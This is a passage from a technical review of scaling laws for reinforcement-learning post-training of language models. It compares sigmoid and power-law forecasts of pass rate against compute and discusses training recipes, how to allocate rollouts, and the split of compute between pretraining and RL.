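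Pretraining researchers usually fit a power law, which here would be $R=A-D/C^{B}$ with $D$ a constant. The sigmoid takes the same form when compute is far above $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$. In that range, doubling the compute halves the remaining distance to the ceiling if $B$ is 1, and quarters it if $B$ is 2. At lower compute, the power law lacks the sigmoid's slow start, which makes a large difference to the forecast. On the longest run, a power law fitted between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours gave a ceiling of 1.0, which would mean the model eventually solves every problem. Starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours instead lowered the ceiling to 0.74. The sigmoid gave 0.645 both times, and the measured pass rate levelled off near 0.65. The power law gave the right ceiling only when fitted to data from 30,000 to 60,000 GPU-hours, by which point most of the budget had been spent.

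### The 100,000 GPU-hour test

Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the pass rate on 1,000 held-out questions from a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems. They left out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, or about one pass through the training questions, when the pass rate climbs quickly and less stable recipes often stall or fluctuate before they settle. They then tried 71 ceilings, from 0.45 to 0.80, with each of 100 midpoints, from 100 to 40,000 GPU-hours. For each pair they found the best $B$, and they kept the combination with the smallest squared error. The upper limit of 0.80 probably did not affect the fits, because the highest ceiling they report for their large runs is 0.71.

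For the main test, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of data and extended it, and the later measurements stayed close to it. They repeated the test with Llama 4 Scout, a larger model that uses only some of its weights for each token. This time they fitted the curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and followed the run to 45,000, and the measurements again stayed close to the curve.

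These forecasts covered only the last, flat part of each curve, so a run that simply stayed stable would have come close to matching them. The fit for the 8-billion-parameter model has $A$ = 0.645, $B$ = 1.70 and $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$ of about 10,900 GPU-hours. With these values, the law implies that the model had made 93% of its possible gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% by 100,000. The second half of the run therefore covered about 5% of the gain, or at most three percentage points. Scout had made about 90% of its gain when its forecast began.

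The test does rule out a straight line, though. By the same fit, the doubling from 25,000 to 50,000 GPU-hours produced about 13% of the total gain. On a straight line, the next doubling would add another 13%.

To find out how much the ceiling varies by chance, the team trained the same recipe three times. The fitted ceilings varied by at most ±0.015, so the team adopted a margin of ±0.02. Ceilings of 0.60 and 0.61 are therefore too close to tell which recipe is better in the long run. When the team fitted the curve for the 100,000 GPU-hour run to different ranges of data, the ceiling stayed between 0.645 and 0.655. However, three runs are few for estimating a spread, and all three used the recipe the team had chosen for its stability.

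If the forecasts hold, they are mainly useful for choosing between training recipes without running each one to the end. A recipe that performs better early on can still have a lower performance ceiling, and Khatri and colleagues warned in a slide at the 2026 ICLR conference that training for longer cannot fix a recipe with a low ceiling.

*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) borrows the formula for theorem proving, with the number of generated attempts as the measure of compute and the share of training problems solved so far as the score. The fitted ceiling varied by about 1.1% when the researchers refitted the curve with part of the data removed. They still use the fitted ceiling only to supplement the results of long runs, because nobody can observe the true ceiling.

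### A power law for the failure rate

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, modelled the questions that a model gets wrong. Their "test loss" $L$ is one minus the pass rate, measured on 500 held-out mathematics problems. They propose

$$\log L=-k(N)\,\log X+E(N),\qquad k(N)=\frac{K_{\max}}{1+N_0/N},$$

where $X$ is either compute or the amount of training data, $N$ is the number of parameters in the model, $E(N)$ sets the height of the line and $k(N)$ its slope. $K_{\max}$ is the steepest slope that any model could reach, and a model with $N_0$ parameters has half of it.

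The evidence comes from 63 models that the team trained with GRPO. They all started from the Qwen2.5 family, which has seven sizes between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. The team ran each configuration three times.

For models that had only been pretrained, one fit gives $K_{\max}$ = 0.135 and $N_0$ = 13.1 billion, so the slope is 0.047 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.114 for the 72-billion one. If both models fail on half of the questions, ten times the compute would lower the smaller model's failure rate to 45% and the larger one's to 38%. Under this fit, ten times the compute would remove at most about 27% of a model's failures, whatever its size.

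Tan and colleagues tested the law in two ways. They used models up to 32 billion parameters to predict the slope for the 72-billion one, and they used the early steps of a run to predict the rest of it. The fits explain more than 99% of the variation in both cases, and also for Llama 3 models from 1 to 70 billion parameters. These close fits are limited evidence for the law, since more than one formula can closely fit a loss that falls smoothly. The extension to 72 billion parameters is more informative, because a bigger model might not follow the pattern of smaller ones. But it concerns only the slope of the line, and the formula doesn't predict the line's height for a new model.

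The law has no ceiling below 100%. Written in terms of the pass rate it becomes

$$R=1-\frac{e^{E(N)}}{X^{k(N)}},$$

which is the power law that Khatri and colleagues tried, with the ceiling set to 1. Their own power-law fit between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours also arrived at a ceiling of 1. So the two teams may well have seen the same kind of curve. A power law can describe the climb very well and go wrong only where the curve flattens.

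An appendix by Tan and colleagues suggests the same. They noticed that their learning curves look S-shaped and wrote an alternative law in which RL can remove only some of a model's failures. When they fitted this law to the first 30% of the steps, it closely matched the rest. Under this law, RL can lower the failure rate by at most 31 percentage points for the 72-billion-parameter model and 19 for the 7-billion-parameter model. They describe the slope in their main law as roughly approximating the steepest part of such a curve. They present the S-shaped law only as a suggestion for later work because several of its components are still undetermined.

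Both teams reuse their training questions, so forecasting their gains means assuming that the reuse stays harmless. Tan and colleagues tested this by using fewer distinct problems while holding the total amount of training data constant. Repeating each problem up to 25 times made no significant difference to the final loss. At 100 repetitions the model overfitted, meaning that it fit the training problems too closely and did worse on new ones. A curve fitted to the first 25 passes would not predict this.

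### Straight line or plateau?

A direct comparison came in October 2026 from Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (a different team from that of the *IsoCompute Playbook*). They set the sigmoid against the log-linear law,

$$R(C)=R_0+B_{\mathrm{lin}}\log\frac{C}{C_{\mathrm{ref}}},$$

where $B_{\mathrm{lin}}$ is the slope and $C_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the compute at which the line passes through the starting score. This is the equation that Ord used for o1, with different symbols, and it has no ceiling.

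They trained Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained model with 14 billion parameters, in two separate runs, one on 48,000 mathematics problems and the other on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted both laws to the scores up to step 200, separately for each of five benchmarks: MATH500 and the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams for mathematics, LiveCodeBench for programming, and ACPBench for planning. Up to that point, the laws were often almost indistinguishable. They then continued both runs to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute.

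Results from the mathematics-only run stayed closer to the straight line. Results from the run with added code curved towards a plateau, and the sigmoid fit them better on MATH500, AIME, ACPBench and the average of all five benchmarks. On those measures, the straight line increasingly overestimated performance as compute grew.

So the same model, with the same algorithm, followed different laws depending on about a tenth of its training data. This may be because the mixed run had got further. At step 200 it scored 46.2% on AIME 2024, against 33.1% for mathematics alone, and it had improved faster, by about 22 points per tenfold increase in compute, against 13. (Ord's figure for o1 was 16.5.) If both runs follow S-shaped curves, the faster one should reach the bend first. The slower one might have bent too with more training, but Cheng and colleagues did not train it for long enough to find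 out.

### Why both laws fit

The same paper offers a theory of why such simple formulas work. In this theory, the model first picks a strategy, such as exhaustive search or algebraic simplification, and then carries it out. The theory assumes that after some point the model stops getting better at carrying out strategies, so all further progress comes from choosing the right ones more often.

Let $u$ be the probability that the model picks a strategy that works. With training time standing in for compute, the equations in the paper's appendix imply that

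$$\frac{du}{dC}\ \propto\ u^2(1-u)^2.$$

Learning is slow when $u$ is close to 0, because the model rarely succeeds and has little to reinforce, and when $u$ is close to 1, because hardly any failures are left to learn from. It is fast in between. GRPO behaves similarly because of its degenerate groups.

This equation gives an S-shaped curve. Cheng and colleagues prove that the sigmoid law and the straight line both approximate it over a limited stretch, though neither matches it exactly. If $u$ rises from $a$ to $b$ during the stretch, the error of the best fit is at most of the order of $(b-a)^2$, so halving $b-a$ cuts the bound to about a quarter. The bound is smaller for the sigmoid in most of the cases they plot, but in one where $u$ rises from 0.65 to 0.95, it is 4.9 percentage points for the sigmoid and 1.75 for the straight line.

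This explains the near-tie up to step 200, but it is weaker support for either law than it may appear. Any smooth curve looks nearly straight over a short enough stretch, and the error of a straight-line approximation generally shrinks with the square of the length of the stretch. The particular contribution is the mechanism, with explicit bounds on the error, but it rests on strong simplifications. The scaling theorems assume a single training question, no random noise in training, and benchmark questions that all benefit from the training, and they leave out the growth in response length.

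If both laws are local approximations, a close fit to the first half of a run is weak evidence of where the run will end. According to the paper's appendix, the fitted values "do not establish long-run performance ceilings", and longer forecasts need separate checks.

### Looking for a ceiling before the bend

The difficulty is already present in the sigmoid law. When $C$ is far below $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$, the law reduces to

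$$R(C)\approx R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{C_{\mathrm{mid}}^{\,B}}\,C^{B}.$$

Early data can therefore determine the fraction in the middle, but they can't separate the ceiling from the midpoint. A high ceiling with a later midpoint can produce nearly the same early scores as a low ceiling with an earlier one. The invented model from before has a ceiling of 0.60 and a midpoint of 4,000 GPU-hours. After 1,000 GPU-hours it scores 0.36, while a model with a ceiling of 0.90 and a midpoint of 8,000 scores 0.37. After 64,000 GPU-hours, they score 0.58 and 0.83.

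The fits by Cheng and colleagues show the problem in real data. They fitted each sigmoid to the same scores twice, changing only whether compute was measured in GPU-hours or training steps.

| Training data | Benchmark | Score at step 200 | Ceiling, fitted on GPU-hours | Ceiling, fitted on steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | MATH500 | 87.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Mathematics | AIME 2024 | 33.1% | 36.1% | 37.9% |
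| Mathematics | LiveCodeBench | 35.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Mathematics and code | MATH500 | 88.3% | 90.4% | 90.9% |
| Mathematics and code | AIME 2024 | 46.2% | 46.6% | 45.8% |
| Mathematics and code | LiveCodeBench | 36.7% | 48.5% | 38.0% |

A ceiling of 100% was the highest value the search allowed. It means that the procedure found no sign of a plateau, and is not a forecast of perfect scores. For the mathematics-only run on LiveCodeBench, the fitted midpoint is beyond a million GPU-hours, although the training used for the fit took only a few thousand. In the last row, the predicted remaining gain is either one point or twelve, depending only on the choice of unit. For the mixed run on AIME, the fit against steps puts the ceiling slightly below the score the model had already reached.

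The obvious remedy is a longer run, but that uses the compute the forecast was supposed to save. Khatri and colleagues could trust their ceilings because their runs had already flattened, which is when knowing the ceiling is least useful. Forecasting only the next doubling of compute is safer. In the invented example, the straight line fitted up to 16,000 GPU-hours is only about two points too high at 32,000 but is badly wrong at 256,000.

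### Other questions, and runs that break down

The held-out questions in the 100,000 GPU-hour test came from the same collection as the training questions, so they measure whether the model can solve more problems of a familiar kind. Khatri and colleagues also found a smooth rise on AIME 2024, which was not part of the training set. But in runs with smaller batches, scores on outside benchmarks stopped improving early while the pass rate on the held-out questions kept rising, so a developer could not have seen the problem from the fitted curve alone.

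RL training may bring no gain on tasks further from the training data. Tan and colleagues trained on mathematics and found modest improvement on other mathematics tests, but almost none on programming and science. The larger models got worse on logic puzzles. In the October 2026 experiments, mathematics training raised Qwen's AIME 2024 score from 14.3% to 33.1%, while its score on a test of using software tools fell from 30.9% to 22.7%. A curve fitted to the mathematics scores would not have predicted that fall. Cheng and colleagues describe a response in which the trained model made the correct tool call, then invented further interaction and repeated the call, which made the answer wrong.

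Their forecasts for coding and planning were also less reliable than those for mathematics, even for the run that included code. But coding performance can be predicted in some settings. When Khatri and colleagues trained one model on mathematics and code together, they fitted a separate curve to held-out questions of each kind, and both forecasts held as training continued. The later study's forecasts may therefore have been less reliable because its benchmarks differed from the training problems, or because only a small share of its data was code. Individual benchmark scores were also noisier than the average of the five, so a forecast that is accurate for the average may not be accurate for each benchmark.

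These predictions assume that training goes smoothly, and it often doesn't. Khatri and colleagues' version of DeepSeek's GRPO recipe became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, as more responses hit the length limit and were truncated. At their usual batch size, runs typically broke down once 10–15% of responses were truncated, and they did not recover without intervention. A sigmoid fitted before the breakdown would have predicted steady improvement, so the truncation rate was a better warning than the curve.

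Researchers deal with unstable runs in different ways, which affects what a published ceiling means. *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) fits sigmoids to most of its runs, but for unstable ones it takes the best score observed before any collapse as the "ceiling". A fitted ceiling, by contrast, is a guess about how a run would score with more compute than anyone has used. In the *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng and colleagues fit their curves only to the points at which a run beats its own previous best. This suits their aim of finding the best score available for each amount of compute, but it means their curves can't show a decline.

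The *IsoCompute Playbook* had to find a "healthy" recipe before fitting anything, and which recipe was healthy depended on how hard the questions were. Training went best on easy questions with a penalty for drifting from the original model and a bonus for keeping its answers varied, but the same two terms made training unstable on hard questions. The claim that RL is predictable therefore applies only to stable recipes, and a developer can be sure a recipe is stable at a given scale only after running it there. Past stability is still some evidence. Khatri and colleagues' final recipe stayed stable for 100,000 GPU-hours on one model and 45,000 on a larger one.

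### Predictable for which measure?

Some measures of progress extrapolate better than others, and pass rate is only one of them. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) showed this with RL in two video games, the space shooter Starpilot and the survival game Craftax. The agents are small networks that learn to play from scratch, not language models, and they write no chain of thought. The numbers therefore don't carry over to reasoning models, but the comparison of measures is instructive.

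The usual measure in games is average points per game. Zheng and colleagues compared it with a version of Elo, the rating system from chess. Both games are single-player, so they staged artificial matches in which two agents play the same set of levels. The agent with more points on a level wins it, and a tie counts as half a win. The win rates between all pairs of agents then determine each agent's rating, with the rating of a randomly moving agent set to zero.

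They fitted a log-linear law to the ratings of the best agents at between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁷ operations of training compute. In Starpilot, each tenfold increase in compute added about 241 points, and in Craftax about 224. Under the Elo formula, a lead of 241 points means winning 80% of the time. The law then had to predict the ratings with ten and a hundred times more compute than the largest run in the fit:

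| Game | Operations | Predicted rating | Actual rating | Error in win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starpilot | 10¹⁸ | 1,152 | 1,111 | +6 points |
| Craftax | 10¹⁸ | 2,043 | 2,088 | −6 points |
| Starpilot | 10¹⁹ | 1,393 | 1,312 | +11 points |
| Craftax | 10¹⁹ | 2,267 | 2,186 | +11 points |

A hundredfold extrapolation is far larger than any in the language-model studies, which extrapolated about threefold at most. At 10¹⁹ operations the forecast was too high in both games, which might mean that the trend was beginning to bend. The test might also have been flawed, because at that scale the team trained only the model size that its formulas recommended, and another size could have done better.

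The same kind of law failed for average points. In Starpilot it fitted the early data well but extrapolated much worse than the law for ratings. In Craftax it didn't fit even the early data. Points depend on how the game's designers reward each achievement, so a small advance in skill can bring a large jump in points or none, whereas a win depends only on which agent scored more.

There is a mathematical link to the sigmoid law. Elo is a logarithmic scale of the odds of winning. If ratings rise in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, the chance of beating a fixed opponent follows

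$$\frac{1}{1+(C_{\mathrm{mid}}/C)^{B}},$$

where $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$ is now the compute at which the two are evenly matched, and $B$ is the slope divided by 400, or about 0.6 for Starpilot. This is Khatri and colleagues' formula with a starting value of 0 and a ceiling of 1. Nobody has to estimate the ceiling, because no agent can win more than 100% of its matches, and that removes the parameter that causes most of the trouble in the language-model fits.

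Even with ratings, some results are irregular. In Craftax, a larger model beat a smaller one at 10¹⁴ operations, lost to it at 3 × 10¹⁴ and led again at 10¹⁵. Zheng and colleagues suspect that agents at the middle budget were switching from fighting to entering dungeons, which earns more reward. This switch would need no extra capacity, so the smaller model would benefit from seeing more of the game for the same compute. For this reason, they left the lowest budget out of part of their fitting. They also doubt that one law could cover every kind of RL task.

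A rating also omits how many levels an agent can complete, because it only ranks the agent against the others in the comparison. A developer who wants to predict how many exam questions a model will solve after ten times more training would have to convert the rating back into a score, and scores extrapolated badly in these games.

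## Which training choices make extra compute pay off?

A fitted curve holds for one recipe, one model and one set of questions, so a developer with more compute can also try to change the curve. Some changes let the model reach the same pass rate in fewer GPU-hours. Others raise the pass rate at which the curve levels off, which matters more in a long training run. Khatri and colleagues used much of their 400,000 GPU-hours to distinguish between these two kinds of change.

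The ScaleRL study started with a baseline close to GRPO and changed one choice at a time, training an 8-billion-parameter model for 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours per variant. ScaleRL combines the changes that worked. Its fitted ceiling of 0.61 was higher than those of the study's own versions of four published recipes, from DeepSeek, Mistral, MiniMax and the DAPO project.

### The loss function and numerical precision

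The loss function determines how much each token contributes to an update. The baseline used the loss from DAPO, a variant of GRPO with a higher upper clipping limit. A token in a successful rollout drops out of the update once it passes that limit. CISPO, a loss from the Chinese company MiniMax, caps a token's weight instead of dropping the token. Each token then moves the model by

$$\min(\rho_{i,t},\,\varepsilon_{\max})\;\hat A_i\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t}),$$

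where the last factor is the direction in which the weights must change to make the token more probable, and $\varepsilon_{\max}$ is the cap. A token whose probability has already grown a lot still counts.

Switching to CISPO raised the fitted ceiling by a large margin. CISPO was also easier to tune, since caps of 4, 5 and 8 gave about the same results, whereas with DAPO's loss the clipping limit changed the ceiling. GSPO, a loss that computes one probability ratio for the whole response, did almost as well as CISPO, but several of its runs collapsed partway through. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint solved the problem for the 8-billion-parameter model but not for the larger Llama 4 Scout.

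More surprisingly, greater numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Developers generate rollouts with one program, built for speed, and update the model with another. Even with identical weights, the two compute slightly different token probabilities. The mismatch is worst at the output layer, which turns the model's internal state into a probability for every possible next token. The ratio $\rho$ divides one program's probability by the other's, so a rounding error looks like a change in the model. The gain came from computing the output layer with 32-bit numbers in both programs.

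Leaving degenerate groups out of the batch average also raised it, as did dropping questions that the model already solved at least 90% of the time. How the team scaled the advantages hardly mattered. Dividing by the group's standard deviation, dividing by the whole batch's, and not dividing at all gave similar curves.

The results on how to overlap generation with updating are less clear. In the older arrangement, the model writes a large batch of rollouts and the trainer makes up to eight updates from it, so the later updates use text from an outdated version of the model. In PipelineRL, generation never stops, and the generating machines receive new weights after every update, even mid-response. This cut idle time and reached the ceiling much sooner. The paper's abstract says that such choices mainly affect efficiency, but an appendix says that this choice also changes the ceiling. The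 longer runs described next support the abstract's claim.

### Why the gains nearly vanished in the final recipe

Khatri and colleagues then started from ScaleRL and changed one choice at a time back to the baseline's version, training each variant for 16,000 GPU-hours. All the fitted ceilings fell within the 0.02 margin of error, including those for the runs without CISPO and without the 32-bit output layer. The runs differed mostly in speed. With the ceilings held equal, the steepness $B$ was 2.01 for ScaleRL and 1.77 for the variant with DAPO's loss.

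Overlap between the choices probably explains much of this. Khatri and colleagues found that the 32-bit layer helps losses like GRPO's and DAPO's a great deal, because it reduces the numerical errors that make them unstable. It matters less for an 8-billion-parameter model trained with CISPO. If a recipe has two protections against the same fault, removing either one does little harm, so an experiment has to remove both to show how much they matter. But Scout did worse without the 32-bit layer even with the rest of ScaleRL in place, so the overlap doesn't hold for every model.

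The length of the runs may also have affected the estimated ceilings. By ScaleRL's fitted values, the model has made about 71% of its possible gain after 4,000 GPU-hours and 97% after 16,000. The ceilings in the first set of comparisons were therefore extrapolated, while those in the second were almost directly observed. The baseline also became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours. The 32-bit layer delayed the instability to about 6,000 GPU-hours and CISPO to about 7,000. A run that is close to breaking down tends to flatten early, and a sigmoid fitted to it will give a low ceiling. Some of the apparent increases in ceiling may therefore have come from runs staying stable for longer. Stability is still valuable for long runs, and it is the main reason Khatri and colleagues give for keeping choices that seem redundant.

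### Batch size, response length and model size

Changes of scale had clearer effects on the ceiling:

| Run | Fitted ceiling | GPU-hours to half the gain |
|---|---|---|
| ScaleRL (8 billion parameters, 768 rollouts per batch, 14,000-token limit) | 0.610 | 2,500 |
| Batch of 512 rollouts | 0.605 | 2,800 |
| Batch of 2,048 rollouts | 0.645 | 10,900 |
| Limit of 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 11,300 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.710 | 4,200 |

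The larger batch and the longer limit each raise the ceiling by 0.035 and make the model take more than four times as long to get halfway to it. Part of the larger batch's delay comes from each step involving more text, since 2,048 rollouts contain 2.7 times as much as 768. The longer limit presumably helps because some problems need more than 14,000 tokens of working, and further training can't fully make up for a shorter limit.

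A developer who compared the two length limits in short runs would choose the wrong one for a long run. If both runs start from a pass rate of 0.3, the fitted curves give pass rates of 0.60 for the short limit and 0.53 for the long one after 16,000 GPU-hours. The long limit has the higher pass rate only after about 35,000 GPU-hours.

Scout, which uses 17 billion parameters per token, surpassed the smaller model's final performance with one sixth as much RL compute. This comparison excludes the compute used to pretrain Scout. Whether a larger model is a better use of total compute depends on the split between pretraining and RL, which Khatri and colleagues did not study.

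### More rollouts per question or more steps?

Even when the recipe and model are fixed, the developer still has to decide how to divide the budget, which is the total number of rollouts. Cheng and colleagues studied this division in the *IsoCompute Playbook*, using about 120,000 hours on Nvidia's H200 chips.

The researchers sorted mathematics questions by how often a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model already solved them. The easy set contained 6,000 questions that the model solved 30–60% of the time, and the hard set contained 5,000 that it solved in at most one of 16 attempts. For each number of rollouts per question, from 8 to 2,048, they fitted a curve of accuracy against total rollouts. The highest curve at a given budget shows the best number of rollouts per question for that budget. They also raised the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, in proportion to the square root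 of the batch size so that large batches were not at a disadvantage.

With few rollouts per question, accuracy rose quickly and then levelled off, while with many it rose slowly at first but kept rising for longer. The best number of rollouts per question therefore increased with the compute budget, up to a limit. On the easy questions, that limit was around 512, and 2,048 rollouts did no better at any budget tested. The limit was lower on the hard questions, where 512 rollouts gave worse final results than smaller numbers did.

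Cheng and colleagues attribute the levelling off to the fixed question set. More rollouts give a more accurate estimate of which responses to reinforce, but they don't add new questions. A further experiment supports this explanation. Increasing rollouts to 512 per question still helped with 6,000 training questions, but with only 500 questions, 256 rollouts worked best and 512 led to overfitting.

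Larger groups probably beat extra steps because all the questions share one set of weights, so an update that helps with one question can damage the answers to another. If the model were learning a single question, theory would favour more steps. On the easy set, some questions that the model could solve at the start ended training with a pass rate near zero. At equal compute, 128 rollouts per question left fewer such questions than 8 did.

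The benefits of large rollout groups also depend on question difficulty. Cheng and colleagues measured how often at least one of four attempts was right, and how often all four were. Large groups mostly helped the model get all four right on easy questions, where finding a correct answer takes few rollouts, and at least one right on hard questions. Average accuracy on the hard set was still highest with moderate groups, because very large ones use much of the budget on questions the model never solves. Smaller groups leave room for more updates on questions the model has begun to solve.

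### Dividing 1.6 million rollouts

A formula in Chen, Gao and Wu (2026), in *CoScale-RL*, gives the expected number of rollouts that belong to a group with at least one success and one failure. If the model solves a question with probability $p$ and writes $N$ rollouts for it, that number is

$$\hat N=N\,[1-p^N-(1-p)^N].$$

The bracket is the chance that a group is informative in this way. Take a budget of 1,638,400 rollouts and batches of 32 questions:

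| Rollouts per question | Update steps | Informative groups if $p$ = 50% | Informative groups if $p$ = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6,400 | 99% | 8% |
| 64 | 800 | 100% | 47% |
| 512 | 100 | 100% | 99% |

For a question the model solves half the time, even eight rollouts nearly always contain both outcomes. For one it solves 1% of the time, 92% of the groups of eight are wasted. Even so, 512 rollouts may be the wrong choice for hard questions, because that leaves only 100 steps, which may be too few to learn much. The formula gives the waste but not the value of another step, so Cheng and colleagues had to find the best balance by experiment.

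They found that both the number of rollouts per question and the number of steps should grow with the budget. If this developer started with 64 rollouts and 800 steps and then received 16 times the compute, 256 rollouts and 3,200 steps would be a reasonable next trial. The exact numbers depend on the model and the questions. The number of questions per batch can usually stay the same. On the easy set, varying it changed accuracy by 1.9%, while varying the number of rollouts changed it by 9.2%. On the hard set the effects were closer, at 2.2% and 3.1%, and too few questions per batch made training unreliable.

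Khatri and colleagues found almost no effect from the number of rollouts per question, which seems to contradict this. But they tried only 8 to 32 rollouts and reduced the number of questions to keep the batch at 768. The gains in the *IsoCompute Playbook* came from many more rollouts per question and larger total batches.

Counting only rollouts also leaves out the compute used for the updates and for any model that grades the responses. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, counted operations for all three in small experiments. With automatic answer checks, training reward was highest when about 72% of the operations went to updates. With a 7-billion-parameter model grading the reasoning steps, the figure was about 44%, partly because the grader used some of the budget. They used only two rollouts per question and trained a small set of added weights, so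 these shares are a poor guide for large runs. The final accuracies were also too close to rank the reward types. The best run for each type scored between 69.8% and 71.4% on 500 questions, where sampling error alone is about two points.

### Pretraining or RL?

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, repeated the whole training of chess models with different splits between pretraining and RL. Few laboratories could afford to do this with a language model. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict moves in human games from the website Lichess, then fine-tuned them to write out several possible continuations before choosing a move. These chains of thought consist only of chess moves. Finally, they trained the models with GRPO on chess puzzles, with a reward of 1 only if every move in the solution was right.

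They ran RL on models of four sizes, between 20 million and 680 million parameters, from checkpoints with different amounts of pretraining. Pretraining loss predicted pass@1 after RL very well. The rank correlation had a magnitude of 0.93 at a low level of RL compute and 0.99 at the highest level. A magnitude of 1 would mean that ranking the models by loss exactly predicted their ranking by pass@1 after RL. The loss predicted puzzle accuracy less well before RL.

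Models that had seen more pretraining data also improved faster during RL. Shen and colleagues combined the two findings in one law,

$$R=f(L)+g(N,T)\,\log_{10}\frac{C}{C_{\mathrm{ref}}},$$

where $L$ is the pretraining loss, $N$ the number of parameters, $T$ the number of pretraining tokens, $C$ the RL compute and $C_{\mathrm{ref}}$ a fixed reference level. The function $f$ gives the pass rate at the reference level and $g$ the gain for each tenfold increase in RL compute. Pretraining therefore pays twice, through a higher pass rate and a steeper slope.

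Pretraining has diminishing returns, so some compute is better spent on RL. For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share of total compute for RL rose from 5% at small budgets to 32% at larger ones. When the team also used the law to choose the model size, the best share rose from about 20% at the budget where a 50-million-parameter model was best to about 28% where a 680-million-parameter model was best. This means RL compute rose from 25% to 39% of pretraining compute, a range that lies between the figures for DeepSeek-R1-Zero and Grok 4.

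These percentages may not apply to language models, which learn far more varied material from much more data. The law also has no ceiling, because most of the runs were too short to determine one, so it may overestimate the share that RL should get at large budgets. Within the tested range, its predictions closely matched the best measured results.

To test this outside chess, they pretrained a 1-billion-parameter language model on up to 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical text, and saved 14 checkpoints. Each checkpoint then went through the same fine-tuning and RL on mathematics problems. Again, lower pretraining loss went with higher accuracy after RL, and checkpoints with more pretraining improved faster. This supports the relationship between pretraining and RL, but because all 14 checkpoints came from one run of one model, it doesn't show how the best split of compute between the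 two changes with the budget.

The chess results also depend on the measure. For the larger models, pass@16 stayed nearly flat during RL and sometimes fell, and extra pretraining often improved it more. A developer with a program that can pick out the correct answer from several attempts might reasonably use less compute for RL than these shares suggest.

### Must the returns run out?

If a flat pass@16 means that RL only makes the model more reliable, the gains will end once the model consistently solves the problems it used to solve only sometimes. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case for this view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and visual problems, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem in some tests. The RL models solved more problems when each model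 had one attempt, but the original models caught up and then passed them when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter model with 128 attempts per problem solved about 9% more of the problems without RL than with it.

Lucky guesses explain little of this. Yue and colleagues read the original model's responses to the hardest elementary problems it had solved, and found at least one sound chain of thought for 24 out of 25. In one of their training runs, pass@1 on the training questions rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell, so RL was making some solutions more reliable and losing others.

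Yue and colleagues treat the original model's pass@256 as an approximate upper bound on what RL can make reliable. Even if they are right, pass@1 was still 42.6 to 43.9 points below that bound after training with six different algorithms, so those runs stopped improving, or would have, for some reason other than reaching it. The bound also depends on the number of attempts. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with enough attempts, even random text would eventually contain a correct solution. They left open whether much more RL could take a model past the original.

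Nvidia's ProRL project tested longer training. According to Khatri and colleagues' summary, training a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours on a mixture of tasks produced solution strategies that its base model lacked. But the gains levelled off at around 3,000 steps. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) continued training from that point with a longer response limit. Mathematics results got worse with the original 16 rollouts per question but started rising again with 512.

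Their explanation may also apply to the lost solutions that Yue and colleagues found. When RL reinforces the correct responses it has sampled, unsampled correct responses can lose probability. A solution that the model writes 1% of the time is missing from 85% of groups of 16 responses, but from only 0.6% of groups of 512. Yue and colleagues saw only a slight improvement in pass@k when they raised the group size from 8 to 32, but they did not test most of the range in *BroRL*. Liu and colleagues conclude that some apparent limits of RL come from too few rollouts, though their experiment supports this only for one plateau in one small model. The benefit of larger groups also ran out in the *IsoCompute Playbook*, which is a reason not to expect adding rollouts to help indefinitely.

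The training objective may be another avoidable cause. Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, point out that standard RL maximises the average of $p$, the chance of solving each question. They propose maximising the average of $\log p$, which can be written as

$$\log p=-\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^k}{k}.$$

Here $(1-p)^k$ is the chance that $k$ attempts all fail. Standard RL keeps only the first term, so it rewards success in one attempt and gives no separate credit for rare successes. Their method includes as many terms as there are rollouts, which in practice only requires dividing the advantage by the group's mean reward instead of its standard deviation. A single success in a group of 16 then gets an advantage of 15, compared with 3.87 under GRPO. The method outperformed GRPO on every model and task tested, and with a perfect checker to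 pick out correct answers, it needed up to 20 times fewer attempts for the same result.

Newer evidence suggests that accuracy can improve without reducing variety. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, ran a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model alongside its RL-trained version on 120 AIME problems. The original model wrote the responses, but the team inserted the RL model's choice wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed, which was at about 4% of positions. This raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the RL model's 19.3%. With 256 attempts, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems and the RL model 61.4%. Most of what RL added was therefore a small number of choices that redirected the rest of the response, and the original model could continue from them. Running both models at every step takes a lot of compute, so the method is more useful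 for diagnosing what RL changes than for saving compute.

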